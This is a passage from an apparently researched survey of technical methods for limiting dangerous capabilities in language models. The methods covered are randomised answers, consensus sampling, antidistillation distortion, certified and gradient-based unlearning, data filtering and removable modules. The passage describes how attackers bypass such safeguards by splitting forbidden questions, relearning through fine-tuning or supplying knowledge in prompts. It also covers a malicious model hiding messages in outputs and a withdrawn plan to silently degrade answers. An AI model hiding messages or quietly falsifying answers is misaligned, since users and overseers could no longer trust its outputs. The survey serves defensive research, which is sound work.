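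The leading models may tolerate noise better than the models in these tests of untargeted noise, which had only seven or eight billion weights. Peng and colleagues found wider safety basins in larger models.

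## Random and restricted answers from a deployed model

A company that serves a model over the internet can leave the model unchanged and randomise or restrict only the answers it sends out. It can treat each question differently, but it has to account for users who collect and combine many answers.

### Inferring a forbidden answer from permitted ones

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) calls such a user an inferential adversary. This user doesn't need the chatbot to produce a forbidden reply, which is what safety tests usually check for. Someone who wants to defraud elderly people could ask what makes a letter from a bank look genuine, how call centres win a customer's trust and which worries are common in old age, then work out the rest. Each question also has honest uses. In an experiment on WMDP questions, small models that split a forbidden question into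 harmless-looking parts extracted more from a filtered model than a standard jailbreak did.

The paper measures the danger by how much more strongly the attacker believes the right answer to the forbidden question. If p is the probability that the attacker gave this answer beforehand and p′ the probability afterwards, then

leakage = p′ · log₂(p′ / p)

An attacker whose confidence rises from 10% to 90% has gained 2.85 bits. One whose confidence rises from 0.1% to 0.9% has also become nine times as confident, but is still almost sure to be wrong. Multiplying by p′, the attacker's new confidence, reduces this second leak to 0.03 bits.

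Expected impermissible information leakage adds this up over every answer that would be dangerous to know, then averages the total over the replies the model might give. Mutual information would also include what the attacker learns about harmless or wrong answers. Glukhov and colleagues deliberately exclude that, so a reply that convinces an attacker of something false does not count as a leak.

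### Sending the real answer only sometimes

To limit the leak, they adapt the randomised-response survey. The system sends the model's real answer with probability t and an empty one otherwise, where

t = leak allowed per answer / largest expected leak from one real answer

and t is 1 if the fraction is larger than that. The same t applies to every question, so an empty reply reveals nothing about the question or its answer.

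The leak from k answers is then at most k times the limit for one answer, plus a term for the dependence between answers. Suppose a device works only if two switches match, and the secret is whether they do. One answer gives the first switch's position, and another gives the second's. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, neither answer alone reveals anything about the secret, but together they reveal it completely. The dependence term accounts for this kind of leak. It is zero if someone who already knows the secret would learn nothing about any answer from the others. It is not zero for the switches, because someone who knows that they match can work out one position from the other.

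Suppose one real answer can leak 0.5 units, and the operator wants 100 answers to leak at most 1 unit in total. If the dependence term is zero, each answer may leak at most 0.01 units, so t is 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, and the system sends a real answer one time in 50. Glukhov and colleagues prove that honest users get exactly a fraction t of the value the uncensored model would have given them, which is 2% here.

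Even this may not hide a single dangerous answer, because the limit applies to the average leak and a real answer still arrives complete. An attacker who asks the same question 100 times has an 87% chance of getting the real answer at least once. The expected leak is then 0.87 × 0.5, or 0.43 units, which is within the limit of 1. To cut the attacker's chance to about 10%, the operator would have to lower t to 0.001, and honest users would get a thousandth of the value.

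The operator also has to know the most that one answer can leak, which depends on what attackers already believe. An attacker who gave the right answer a one-in-a-thousand chance learns about 10 bits from full disclosure, while one who gave it a one-in-a-million chance learns about 20. Allowing for the second attacker halves t. As with Pufferfish, the guarantee covers only the beliefs that somebody considered, and nobody has calculated the worst case for a real language model.

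A cleverer mechanism might waste fewer honest answers, but another of the theorems limits every mechanism that keeps the leak per answer within a bound. The information that an honest user gains from an answer is at most the sum of

- the leak allowed per answer
- the uncertainty about the honest question that would remain for someone who knew the answer to the forbidden one
- the information that the reply gives an attacker about harmless or wrong answers to the forbidden question.

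The middle quantity is zero when a toxicologist and a poisoner want to know the same thing, but it is large when an honest user asks about train times, and the theorem then hardly restricts the answer. The privacy funnel led to much the same conclusion about entanglement. But the theorem measures value by how far a reply moves the user's beliefs, whether or not the reply is true. A convincing falsehood would count as useful to the toxicologist, so the real value of the answers could be well below the theorem's limit.

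### Randomising only flagged questions

A developer could avoid most of this loss by randomising only the answers to questions that a classifier flags as dangerous. If the classifier flags 1% of honest questions and t is 0.02, honest users keep about 99% of the value.

The guarantee then covers only the flagged questions. An inferential adversary asks questions that look harmless, and the system answers them in full. If each unflagged answer can leak up to 0.02 units, 100 of them can leak up to 2 units, twice the limit in the example. To restore the guarantee, the classifier would have to recognise every question whose answer helps the adversary, including those whose answers help only in combination with others.

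An attacker who gets an empty reply also learns that the classifier flagged the question and that rephrasing might help. If the classifier were good enough for the guarantee to hold, the operator could refuse every flagged question, as it could with ECO, and honest users would lose only the remaining 2% of the value on those questions.

### Comparing a model with one that never saw the text

Another approach avoids having to define which answers are dangerous. It limits how much more likely a model is to give any answer than some safer model would be. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, developed this idea to stop models from reproducing copyrighted works. For each work C, they compare the model p with a "safe" model trained without access to C. The model is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x, every work C and every output y,

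p(y | x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(y | x)

A model that has never seen a long poem has almost no chance of producing it. If that chance is one in a trillion and k is 10, the protected model's chance is at most about one in a billion.

Training a separate safe model for every work would be impractical, so Vyas and colleagues split the training data in two and train a model on each half. If each work appears in only one document, at least one of the two models has never seen it. Their algorithm gives every output the smaller of its two probabilities, then scales the results up so that they add to 1:

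p(y | x) = min{q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)} / Z(x)

Here q₁ and q₂ are the two models, and Z(x) is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of the two models' probabilities. Z(x) is 1 if the models agree completely and 0 if they have no outputs in common. No output becomes more than 1/Z(x) times as likely as it is under either model, so k is at most log₂(1/Z(x)).

The following example adapts one of theirs and adds a hazardous method that documents in both halves describe:

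| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Smaller of the two | After scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem A, in the first half only | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Poem B, in the second half only | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| The hazardous method | 10% | 10% | 10% | 17% |
| Other text | 50% | 50% | 50% | 83% |

The algorithm removes both poems without adding noise or requiring anyone to identify them. But it makes the hazardous method a more likely output, because both models have learned it.

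Vyas and colleagues deliberately allow a model to use ideas from everything it has read, because copyright protects the wording of a work and not its ideas. A developer who wanted to hide an idea would have to keep it out of at least one of the models. If the idea appears in 300 papers, a developer who cannot identify those papers would have to split the data into 301 parts to be sure that one part lacks it. Each model would then learn from only 1/301 of the data, and a model that had never read about the idea might still infer it.

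Calculating the smaller probability for every possible text is also impractical, so the paper gives a version that works by trial and error. It draws answers from a model trained on all the data until one is at most 2^k times as likely under that model as under each safe model. If it accepts a share ν of the draws, no answer becomes more than 2^k/ν times as likely as under either safe model. With 2^k = 8 and half the draws accepted, the limit is 16. This version never abstains, so when the models disagree it accepts fewer draws, which can make it run for a long time and weakens its guarantee. If it accepts one draw in 1,000, the limit rises to 8,000.

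The guarantee covers one prompt at a time. If each of 100 replies can be twice as likely as under a safe model, a text assembled from all 100 could be 2^100 times as likely. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that near access-free models can still enable word-for-word copying. These models offer no guarantee against a series of prompts, or against a single prompt that uses a work's ideas but not its wording.

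### Answering only where models agree

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, extend this technique to cases in which some of the models may be malicious. They are concerned with harm that nobody can detect by reading the output, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary picture. The operator has several models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. Given a prompt, the algorithm works as follows:

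1. It picks a model at random and draws an answer from it.
2. It calculates the probability that each of the models gives to this answer.
3. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all of them.
4. If it rejects the answer, it starts again. After R rejections, it abstains.

Suppose there are three models and s is 2. If they give an answer probabilities of 8%, 9% and 10%, the algorithm accepts it with probability 8.5/9, or 94%. If one model gives it 30% and the other two each give it one in a million, the algorithm accepts it with probability one in 100,000.

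For any set of unsafe outputs, the probability that the algorithm produces one of them is at most R times the average probability for the s safest models. If two of the three models each have a one-in-a-million chance of revealing a secret and R is 20, the combined system's chance is at most 20 in a million, whatever the third model does. An unsafe model can convey at most log₂(R + 1) bits of hidden information per answer, or about 4.4 bits for R = 20, but the total can grow over repeated answers.

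The algorithm abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R, where Z is the average of the s smallest probabilities that the models assign to an answer, summed over all possible answers. If most of the models are safe, Z depends on how much the safe models' answers overlap. With two safe models out of three and an overlap of 0.2, the algorithm abstains at most 35% of the time for R = 10 and at most 12% for R = 20. A larger R makes the algorithm abstain less often but allows more risk.

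In a small test with 30 image prompts, two of the three sources were ordinary and the third hid a 20-digit number in each picture. Choosing a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time, but consensus sampling never returned one. It abstained on 37% of prompts with R = 1 and on none with R = 4. This was an easy case, because the malicious source put all its probability on the one picture it produced, which made its pictures stand out.

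With text, the overlap between models can shrink exponentially as answers get longer, so the algorithm might abstain from almost every long reply. Kalai and colleagues expect more overlap for short, tightly specified answers, such as chemical formulas. That is unhelpful for a capability ceiling, because if three models have all learned the formula of a nerve agent from the same textbooks, they give it similar probabilities and the algorithm accepts it. The theorem doesn't prevent this. If the safest models give the formula with probability 30%, the bound at R = 4 is 120%, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 100%. Kalai and colleagues also expect little benefit against jailbreaks, since some jailbreaks work on many models.

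A developer could instead use a reference model that has never learned the dangerous subject. Vyas and colleagues mention training the safe model on a small, carefully checked dataset. The comparison would then reject hazardous answers, but also any useful answer that the reference model was very unlikely to give. The developer would need an effective way to keep the subject out of the reference model, and could then release that model instead. Somebody with the more capable model's weights could still run it without the comparison.

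### Distorting answers so that rivals cannot learn from them

Some developers have a different reason to make their models' outputs less useful. A competitor can collect answers from a developer's model (the teacher) and train a smaller model (the student) on them, a form of distillation. The answers are especially valuable if they include a reasoning trace, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its conclusion. In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) try to distort these traces so that they remain useful to a reader but are poor training data.

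The developer doesn't know which student the competitor will train, so it uses a small model of its own, called the proxy. Before answering any questions, it calculates how to change the proxy's weights to make it worse at some task, such as mathematics. It then keeps two copies of the proxy, one unchanged and one with its weights moved slightly in that direction. For every token of an answer, the software does three things:

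1. It calculates the teacher's probability for each candidate token.
2. It runs both copies of the proxy and calculates Δ̂, the amount by which each token's log probability is higher in the worse copy, divided by the size of the change to the weights.
3. It draws the next token with probability proportional to exp(log p_T / τ + λΔ̂).

Here p_T is the teacher's probability, τ is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the distortion. A token has a high Δ̂ if training the proxy on it would make the proxy worse at the task. Suppose the teacher gives two tokens 60% and 40%, τ is 1, and λΔ̂ is 0 for the more likely token and 0.7 for the other. The probabilities become 43% and 57%, so the software is now more likely to pick the token to which the teacher gave the lower probability.

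Savani and colleagues compared this directed change with random variation from a higher temperature, which makes all the unlikely tokens more common. They used a teacher with seven billion weights and a proxy and student with three billion each. The student came from a different model family than the proxy. With the directed method, training on the teacher's traces left the student worse than before distillation, while the teacher still scored 70% on mathematics problems. Raising the temperature enough to do the same damage cut the teacher's accuracy to 20%. Aiming the distortion helped, as it did with *Panacea*'s changes to the weights.

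Later tests found several weaknesses in the defence. *The Distillation Game* (2026) raised the student's accuracy by 2.6 percentage points with a simple filter that removed traces containing characters from an unexpected script or repeating a token more than eight times in a row. When the researchers used a proxy of a different size, the original strength setting cut the teacher's accuracy to 21%. Weakening the distortion brought it back to 82%, but a student that adapted to the defence then scored 12 points higher than one that didn't. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026), settings that lowered the teacher's performance by 10% and 30% gave almost no protection once the student had further training.

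Honest users also see the damage. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, found traces that switched language partway through answering an English question, and others that reached the right result through meaningless fragments. A developer who checked only the final answers would miss these faults. Their own method trains a small add-on to the teacher in advance, which avoids running a proxy for every token and produces more natural text. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) proposes changing only a few influential parts of each trace, to keep it coherent and make the changes harder to detect.

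A developer can also rewrite the whole trace after the model has finished it. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) gives the accuracy of a student with three billion weights on two mathematics tests after different kinds of training:

| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Original traces | 57.7% | 15.4% |
| Rewritten traces | 8.6% | 8.2% |
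| Final answers without traces | 5.2% | 6.8% |

Rewriting the reasoning greatly reduced what the student learned, and according to *The Distillation Game* it did not lower the teacher's accuracy. But the student learned even less from the final answers alone, so in this test openly withholding the reasoning worked at least as well as distorting it. Rewriting may still be worthwhile for users who want to read the reasoning, if the rewritten version remains a sound explanation.

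### A silent error or an open refusal

In June 2026, Anthropic planned to make its new model, Claude Fable 5, give worse answers to requests about developing advanced language models, without telling users. The company wanted to avoid helping competitors who might build powerful systems without adequate protections. The model already had visible safeguards for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Willison (2026) quotes the original wording about the hidden safeguards: they "will not be visible to the user". They would work by altering the prompt, adjusting the activations or applying a small amount of extra fine-tuning.

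The plan lasted about a day and a half. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, critics said academics would be unable to test the model properly and nobody could trust a model that might become less capable without notice. Anthropic backed down, as Dent (2026) reported in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*. The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a visible safeguard that passes such requests to a less capable model.

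When a classifier makes a mistake, users are more likely to notice if the restriction is visible. That same week, a writer for Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?", and the safeguards moved him to the weaker model. He could see the switch, and a day later the question got a normal response. If the system had quietly given him a worse answer instead, he might not have noticed anything wrong.

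Such mistakes can outnumber the attacks that a classifier catches, because attackers are rare. Suppose 100 questions in a million come from attackers, and a classifier flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. It flags 90 questions from attackers and about 10,000 from honest users, so more than 99% of the deliberately wrong answers go to honest users. An open refusal would delay and annoy these users, but they could look elsewhere. A false answer about a drug dose could lead one of them to harm a patient.

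Many silent errors are easy to discover, which weakens the argument for using them instead of refusals. The argument is that a refusal shows attackers they have been caught, so they can keep rephrasing a question until it gets through. But an attacker can also ask questions whose answers he already knows. If the system falsifies 30% of its replies on a subject, ten such questions will expose at least one error 97% of the time. If it gives a different wrong answer each time, he may detect the error by asking the same question twice. If it always repeats the same wrong answer, he can compare it with another model's answer. Code is even easier to check, because he can run it.

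Some answers take a lot of work to check. An attacker given a wrong step in a chemical synthesis might lose weeks of work and hard-to-obtain materials, so silent errors could slow him down considerably. An honest chemist given the same answer would lose as much and have less reason to suspect it.

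## Unlearning, data filtering and removable modules

Randomizing or distorting a model's answers leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model, where anyone who has the weights can still extract it. A developer can instead delete the knowledge after training, keep it out of the training data, or confine it to a part of the model that is easy to remove. Certified unlearning, a form of the first approach, uses noise in much the same way as differential privacy.

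### Deleting records with a certificate

When people ask a company to delete their data, a model already trained on that data may still reflect it. Retraining without those records would solve the problem, but it means repeating the full training run. Certified unlearning takes less computation and comes with a proof that the result is statistically close to a retrained model.

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, borrowed the inequality from differential privacy. Let D be the training data, F the records to delete, A the training algorithm and U the deletion procedure. For every set S of possible models,

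Pr[U(A(D)) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D without F) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. Someone who examines the model can therefore hardly tell whether it learned from F and then lost it, or never saw F at all.

After unlearning, a model's weights can be close to the retrained weights and still reveal that a deleted record was in the training data. Suppose only one record in the dataset has a certain feature. A model trained without that record has a weight of exactly zero for the feature, so even a weight of 0.001 reveals that the record was there, and noise is needed to hide the difference.

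The method of Guo and colleagues works for linear classifiers, which multiply each feature of an input by a weight and add up the results:

1. Before training, the software draws a random vector b and adds the term b·w to the loss, where w is the list of weights. This tilts the trained model slightly in a random direction.
2. To delete a record, it calculates Δ, the record's contribution to the gradient, and H, the curvature of the loss on the remaining records. It then changes the weights from w to w + H⁻¹Δ.
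3. It calculates an upper limit on the gradient that is left over, which would be zero if the new weights were exactly right for the remaining data. It adds this limit to a running total.
4. If the total exceeds σε/c, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in b and c = √(2 ln(1.5/δ)), it retrains the model from scratch.

Suppose the model is a single number that minimises the squared error on 10, 20, 30 and 60. Training gives their average, 30. To delete the 60, the software calculates Δ = 2 × (30 − 60) = −60 and H = 2 × 3 = 6, and moves the number by Δ/H = −10, to 20, the average of the other three. With squared error the step is exact, so it needs no noise. With other losses, the curvature changes as the weights move, so the step lands slightly off the minimum. The direction of this error could reveal the deleted record, but the random tilt b hides it, because a slightly different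 b would have made the same weights the exact minimum.

The running total works like a privacy budget. A larger σ allows more deletions before the model needs retraining, but lowers its accuracy. In a test on a million photographs of ten kinds of scene, preparing the model for just over 10,000 deletions, about 1% of the data, lowered its accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. Each deletion took half a second, compared with two minutes for retraining.

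In this test, Guo and colleagues deleted records only from a linear classifier. A large network trained on other, public images had already turned each photograph into a list of features for the classifier to use. The test therefore avoided the hardest part, which is deleting records from the large network itself. In a language model, knowledge of toxins would be in the equivalent network.

### Certificates for neural networks

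The loss of a neural network has many low points, so the correction in step 2 comes with no proof. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, rely on noise instead. Their main procedure shrinks the list of weights to a maximum length, then fine-tunes the model on the retain set alone:

w_new = w − γ · (clip(g) + λw) + noise

Here g is the gradient, γ is the learning rate and λ pulls the weights towards zero. The procedure resembles DP-SGD, but it never uses the records in the forget set. Each step is therefore post-processing that blurs the original weights a little more. Once the guarantee holds, ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set restores the model's lost performance.

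The researchers tried this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a network of only about 20,000 weights. They deleted a random tenth of the data at ε = 1 and counted the passes through the data needed to reach a given accuracy:

| Target accuracy | Retraining from scratch | All the noise at once, then fine-tuning | Noisy fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 |
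| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 |

Noisy fine-tuning saved 44% of the passes at the middle target but only 23% at the highest. In a harder test with 100 classes and a network pretrained on public images, noisy fine-tuning reached 60% accuracy in 32 passes and retraining in 34. DP-SGD did not exceed 20% accuracy within 50 passes, even at ε = 50, because protecting thousands of records as a group requires far more noise.

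As with DP-SGD, larger networks lose more accuracy from the noise. In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) applied noisy fine-tuning to a small image transformer, and its accuracy fell from 88% to below 20%. Another 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning did not restore it. They greatly reduced the collapse by adding noise to one block of weights at a time while holding the rest fixed. They also reduced the noise by assuming a limit on the distance between the original model and a retrained one. They have to estimate that limit, so the certificate depends on the estimate.

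Dolgova and Stich also explain why a certificate that holds for any starting weights can't save much work over retraining. Suppose 100 noisy steps from the trained weights give an accuracy of at least 85% in 99% of runs. With ε = 1, the same 100 steps from random weights must then fall below 85% in no more than about 2.7% of runs. Those 100 steps would therefore train the model from scratch, so retraining would not have needed much longer.

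The certificate also does not guarantee that the model is useful. For noisy fine-tuning, it means that the unlearned model is hard to tell apart from a retrained one that has gone through the same noise, which can be true because the noise has ruined both.

The certificate covers only the records on the developer's list, which is the bigger limitation for a capability ceiling. It covers those records as a group, so the same ε applies to a thousand listed papers as to one, unlike in differential privacy. But if the developer lists 300 papers on a hazardous method and misses another, the certificate remains valid and the model may still be able to explain the method. Even if the list is complete, the unlearned model is only certified to be close to a model trained on everything else, and that model could infer the method, as GPT-3.5 inferred the hidden cities. Certified unlearning therefore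 can't limit capabilities better than filtering the data before training, though it saves the developer some of the cost of retraining.

### Forget losses and retain losses

Most attempts to remove dangerous subjects from language models have no certificate. The developer fine-tunes the model to minimise

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

The retain loss is usually the prediction error on text worth keeping, or a penalty for differing from the original model on that text. RMU's forget loss is computed from the model's activations, but many others are computed from the probability p(x) that the model gives to a text x in the forget set. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ones. The first, gradient ascent, minimises the average of log p(x), which makes the text less and less likely. Log p(x) has no lower limit, so training can keep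 damaging the model indefinitely.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) minimises the average of

−(2/β) · log s(−β log(p(x)/p₀(x)))

where p₀ is the original model's probability, s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and β controls how soon the pressure eases. At the start, NPO pushes as hard as gradient ascent. With β = 1, the pressure falls to about 2% of its initial strength once the text is a hundred times less likely than before.

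These losses reliably lower test scores, but the knowledge tends to return. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies reporting that fine-tuning can undo existing defences for open-weight models within several hundred steps.

To test whether unlearning has erased facts from a model's weights, researchers apply unlearning to two unrelated batches of facts on the same subject, retrain the model on one batch and then ask about the other. The retraining data does not contain the answers, so any that the model recovers must have remained in its weights. Xiao and colleagues cite recovery rates above 88% in such tests. Fine-tuning on harmless text can also bring back removed facts.

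In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) distinguish three outcomes of unlearning: the model stops expressing the knowledge, its internal representations of the knowledge become weaker, or it becomes equivalent to a model retrained without the data to be forgotten. They argue that hazardous knowledge requires the third, but found that none of the gradient-based methods they surveyed achieved it.

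### Avoiding damage to shared knowledge

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, trace the problem to the damage unlearning does to representations that different facts share. A model can become less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" by losing the fact itself, for example, or by losing the general concept of "capital". By comparing changes to a small model's weights, they found that unlearning this fact also weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid", 84% as strongly. Fine-tuning the model on other capitals then repairs the shared representations, which also restores its ability to answer "Paris".

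The effect also depended on language. Unlearning the English sentence weakened the German version about half as much as the English one, the Russian version 16% as much, and the Portuguese version 4% as much. A developer who removes a hazardous fact using English text might therefore leave it available in another language.

In 50 further runs, Sondej and Yang found that unlearning survived an attack only if it happened before the loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%. An attack could restore nearly everything the model lost after that point. Many earlier experiments let the retain-set loss rise much further, which may explain why their unlearning did not last.

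CIR is therefore designed to leave the shared parts unchanged. An update to a layer's weights is the product of the activations entering the layer and the gradients at its output. Before calculating the update, CIR removes the directions in which each of these varies most across the forget set, on the assumption that common directions represent general concepts. If an activation is (10, 1) and the removed direction is (1, 0), only (0, 1) remains. The researchers removed about 24 directions from the activations and 36 from the gradients.

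On Llama 3.1 8B, CIR reduced post-attack accuracy 80 times as much as the best rival method on WMDP biology questions, and 30 times as much on cybersecurity questions. It also did much less damage to ordinary text prediction. The ratios are so large partly because the rival methods barely reduced post-attack accuracy. The final scores are imprecise because they came from only about 22 biology and 33 cybersecurity questions. Sondej and Yang also note that protecting a real model would require removing orders of magnitude more facts.

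Xiao and colleagues retested CIR and added a method of their own, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which removes the common directions from the forget loss as well. Their results on WMDP cybersecurity questions were:

| Method | MMLU | WMDP after unlearning | WMDP after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1% | 57.6% | – |
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU with CIR | 64.1% | 28.0% | 50.5% |
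| Sondej and Yang's forget loss | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| The same loss with CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| The same loss with CIR and MCU | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

After relearning, the RMU model had regained 91% of the original margin over guessing. The best combination had only 20% of that margin and kept nearly all of its MMLU score. CIR made little difference when combined with RMU, so the choice of forget loss mattered too.

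Xiao and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation based on a simplified model of training. After T steps, an attacker has repaired a share of about 1 − exp(−cvT) of the damage in a given direction, where v is the variance of the activations in that direction and c is a constant. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By the time the attacker has repaired 99% of the damage in the high-variance direction, they have repaired only about 4.5% in the low-variance direction.

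*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) develops the same idea. The method first trains a temporary add-on that brings out the unwanted behaviour, so that the update targets the right representations. It then weakens up to 512 dominant directions in the weight gradients, instead of deleting them, and applies a single update. A run takes 5 to 20 minutes.

The tests of RepSelect used three models and five datasets, covering both dangerous knowledge and bad habits such as flattery. Each method ran until it had done the same small amount of damage to ordinary text prediction. After relearning, RepSelect's reduction in the probability of an unwanted answer was 4 to 40 times as large as that of the best of five rivals, with a median of 10. On Llama 3.1 8B, relearning raised the probability of recalling the hazardous biology answers only from 1.7% to 3.3%. An attacker who knew how RepSelect worked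 and targeted the same directions did worse than one who used ordinary fine-tuning.

These ratios can also hide small absolute changes. In one test on encouraging animal abuse, the probability of each token in a harmful answer fell by only 13%. Sondej and colleagues reply that the reductions multiply across tokens, so a 50-token answer would keep about 0.1% of its original probability. That calculation applies to one exact answer, but the model could phrase the same harmful advice in many other ways.

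The attacks were also small. For the biology test, the attacker made ten passes through 282 short texts. That is realistic for someone with little data, but someone with a library of virology papers could do much more.

### Leaving the subject out of training

O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering against a much larger attack. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some of them without text related to biological threats. Filtering worked in two stages:

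1. A program searched every document for terms from a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 scientific papers. About 92% of the documents passed without further checks.
2. A small classifier read the documents containing at least two of the terms and removed those it judged hazardous.

The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training did. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged, 8.4% of the main training data. Much of that text must have been harmless, and the researchers say they deliberately erred on the side of removing too much. They saw no loss of ability outside biology.

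The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to complete answers to WMDP biology questions without seeing the options, but they still did somewhat better than guessing on multiple-choice questions. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations when it detects the forbidden subject, was slightly more effective than filtering on the multiple-choice questions.

The order reversed when the researchers attacked the models. They fine-tuned each one on the papers behind the blocklist for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as the models with defences added after training. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, because the knowledge it suppressed could still be recovered. The filtered models would have had to learn about biological threats from the beginning, and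 the Wikipedia text taught them nothing about the subject.

The attack still used only about 0.05% as many tokens as the original training. The unfiltered model scored only about 50% on the biology questions, so it could answer about a third of them without guessing. A larger model might learn more from the same attack, or infer more from the documents that remained. The experiment shows that filtering greatly increases the training an attack needs, but it doesn't show how much an attack on a leading model would need.

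### Knowledge in a removable part

Like adding noise to the gradients, filtering the training data gives everyone the same model unless the developer trains another one. Filtering also depends on labels, so a hazardous document that the classifier misses goes into the general training data.

Selective gradient masking (SGTM), a method from December 2025, addresses both problems by reserving some of the weights for the dangerous subject. When a training example is labeled dangerous, SGTM sets the gradients for all other weights to zero, so the example changes only the reserved weights. The developer can later delete those weights. In tests, SGTM removed knowledge of one language from a small bilingual model and knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. When some of the labels were wrong, it gave a better trade-off than data filtering between removing the target knowledge and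 keeping the rest. Restoring the lost knowledge by fine-tuning took seven times as many steps as it did after RMU.

The method tolerates wrong labels, probably because the reserved weights are also active during ordinary training. Once those weights hold most of the model's information about viruses, training on an unlabelled page about viruses may mainly change them, because they already process that kind of text.

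GRAM, the method behind the experimental model with 16 versions, extends this to several subjects. It adds neurons to every layer and divides them into modules, one for each subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, it can use its general knowledge to predict the text, but training updates only the virology module. Anthropic and its partner AE Studio used modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rarely used programming language. Producing the same versions by filtering the data would take 16 training runs.

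The researchers tried seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. At every size, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering, both at removing knowledge of the subject and at resisting an attacker who had a small amount of harmful training data. Deleting the module made a bigger difference in larger models, and the knowledge became relatively harder to recover.

These are early results. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could carry out a dangerous task, and Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model. Anyone who steals the complete model also gets all its modules, so the protection applies only to copies from which the developer has deleted the modules.

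### Knowledge that returns through the prompt

After a developer removes a subject from a model's weights, a user can still supply it in the prompt. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called this "ununlearning". They argued that even perfect deletion is insufficient, because language models can learn from text in the prompt. If a developer removes a concept but keeps the simpler ones that define it, the model can still make use of a description of it. Removing those simpler concepts as well would damage everything else that depends on them. The researchers concluded that developers would still need to filter a model's inputs and outputs.

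O'Brien and colleagues confirmed this problem in their filtered models, which lacked the hazardous knowledge but could use it when it was in the prompt. A search tool could also supply it, so the user would not need to find the right paper. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, which suggests combining it with filtering. But no defence they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the missing text.

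One reply is that the user has to get the information from somewhere. If a method appears in no public source, a model that never learned it can't retrieve it, and someone who already has it needs the model less. This is persuasive when the method is secret, but less so when it is in a published paper that a novice can find and can't follow, because language models are especially good at explaining difficult papers.

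RepSelect's results don't contradict the argument, because they concern a different attack. When the prompt included five example questions and answers about other hazardous facts, the unmodified Llama model scored 51.7% on the biology test, the NPO model 51.1% and the RepSelect model 0.1%. The examples did not contain the answers to the test questions, so the test measured whether a prompt could bring back knowledge from the weights. It did not show how the model would respond to a prompt that contained the knowledge itself. A model that had stopped giving intelligible answers on the subject would also score near zero.

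### Reducing a skill in a released model

Developers rarely say they have deliberately made a commercial model worse at something. Anthropic was an exception in April 2026, when it released Claude Opus 4.7 and said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cybersecurity abilities during training. The announcement did not describe the method or give measurements of its effect.

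Opus 4.7 was clearly better at software engineering than its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Its cybersecurity abilities were about the same, according to the blogger thezvi's summary of Anthropic's safety report in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*. A successful targeted reduction would produce that pattern, but so might a training mix that happened to contain little on cybersecurity. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without a version trained in the ordinary way for comparison.

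Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* gives clearer evidence about entanglement. Anthropic avoided training Opus 5, released in July 2026, on cybersecurity tasks. The model still improved substantially at them, which Anthropic attributes to its greater general ability. Quartz (2026) reported that in a test on open-source software, Opus 5 found vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time, close to the 80% of Anthropic's more powerful Mythos 5. But Opus 5 turned them into working exploits in only 4 challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5.

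Finding a vulnerability is much like finding any other bug, so a good programming model will learn to do it. Exploiting one requires techniques that programmers seldom need. The gap between the two scores may therefore reflect how much each skill overlaps with ordinary programming, although Mythos 5 is also the stronger model in general. Leaving out specialised training seems to have left exploitation, the more dangerous skill, weaker, but it did not prevent improvement at finding vulnerabilities.

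### Comparison with noise

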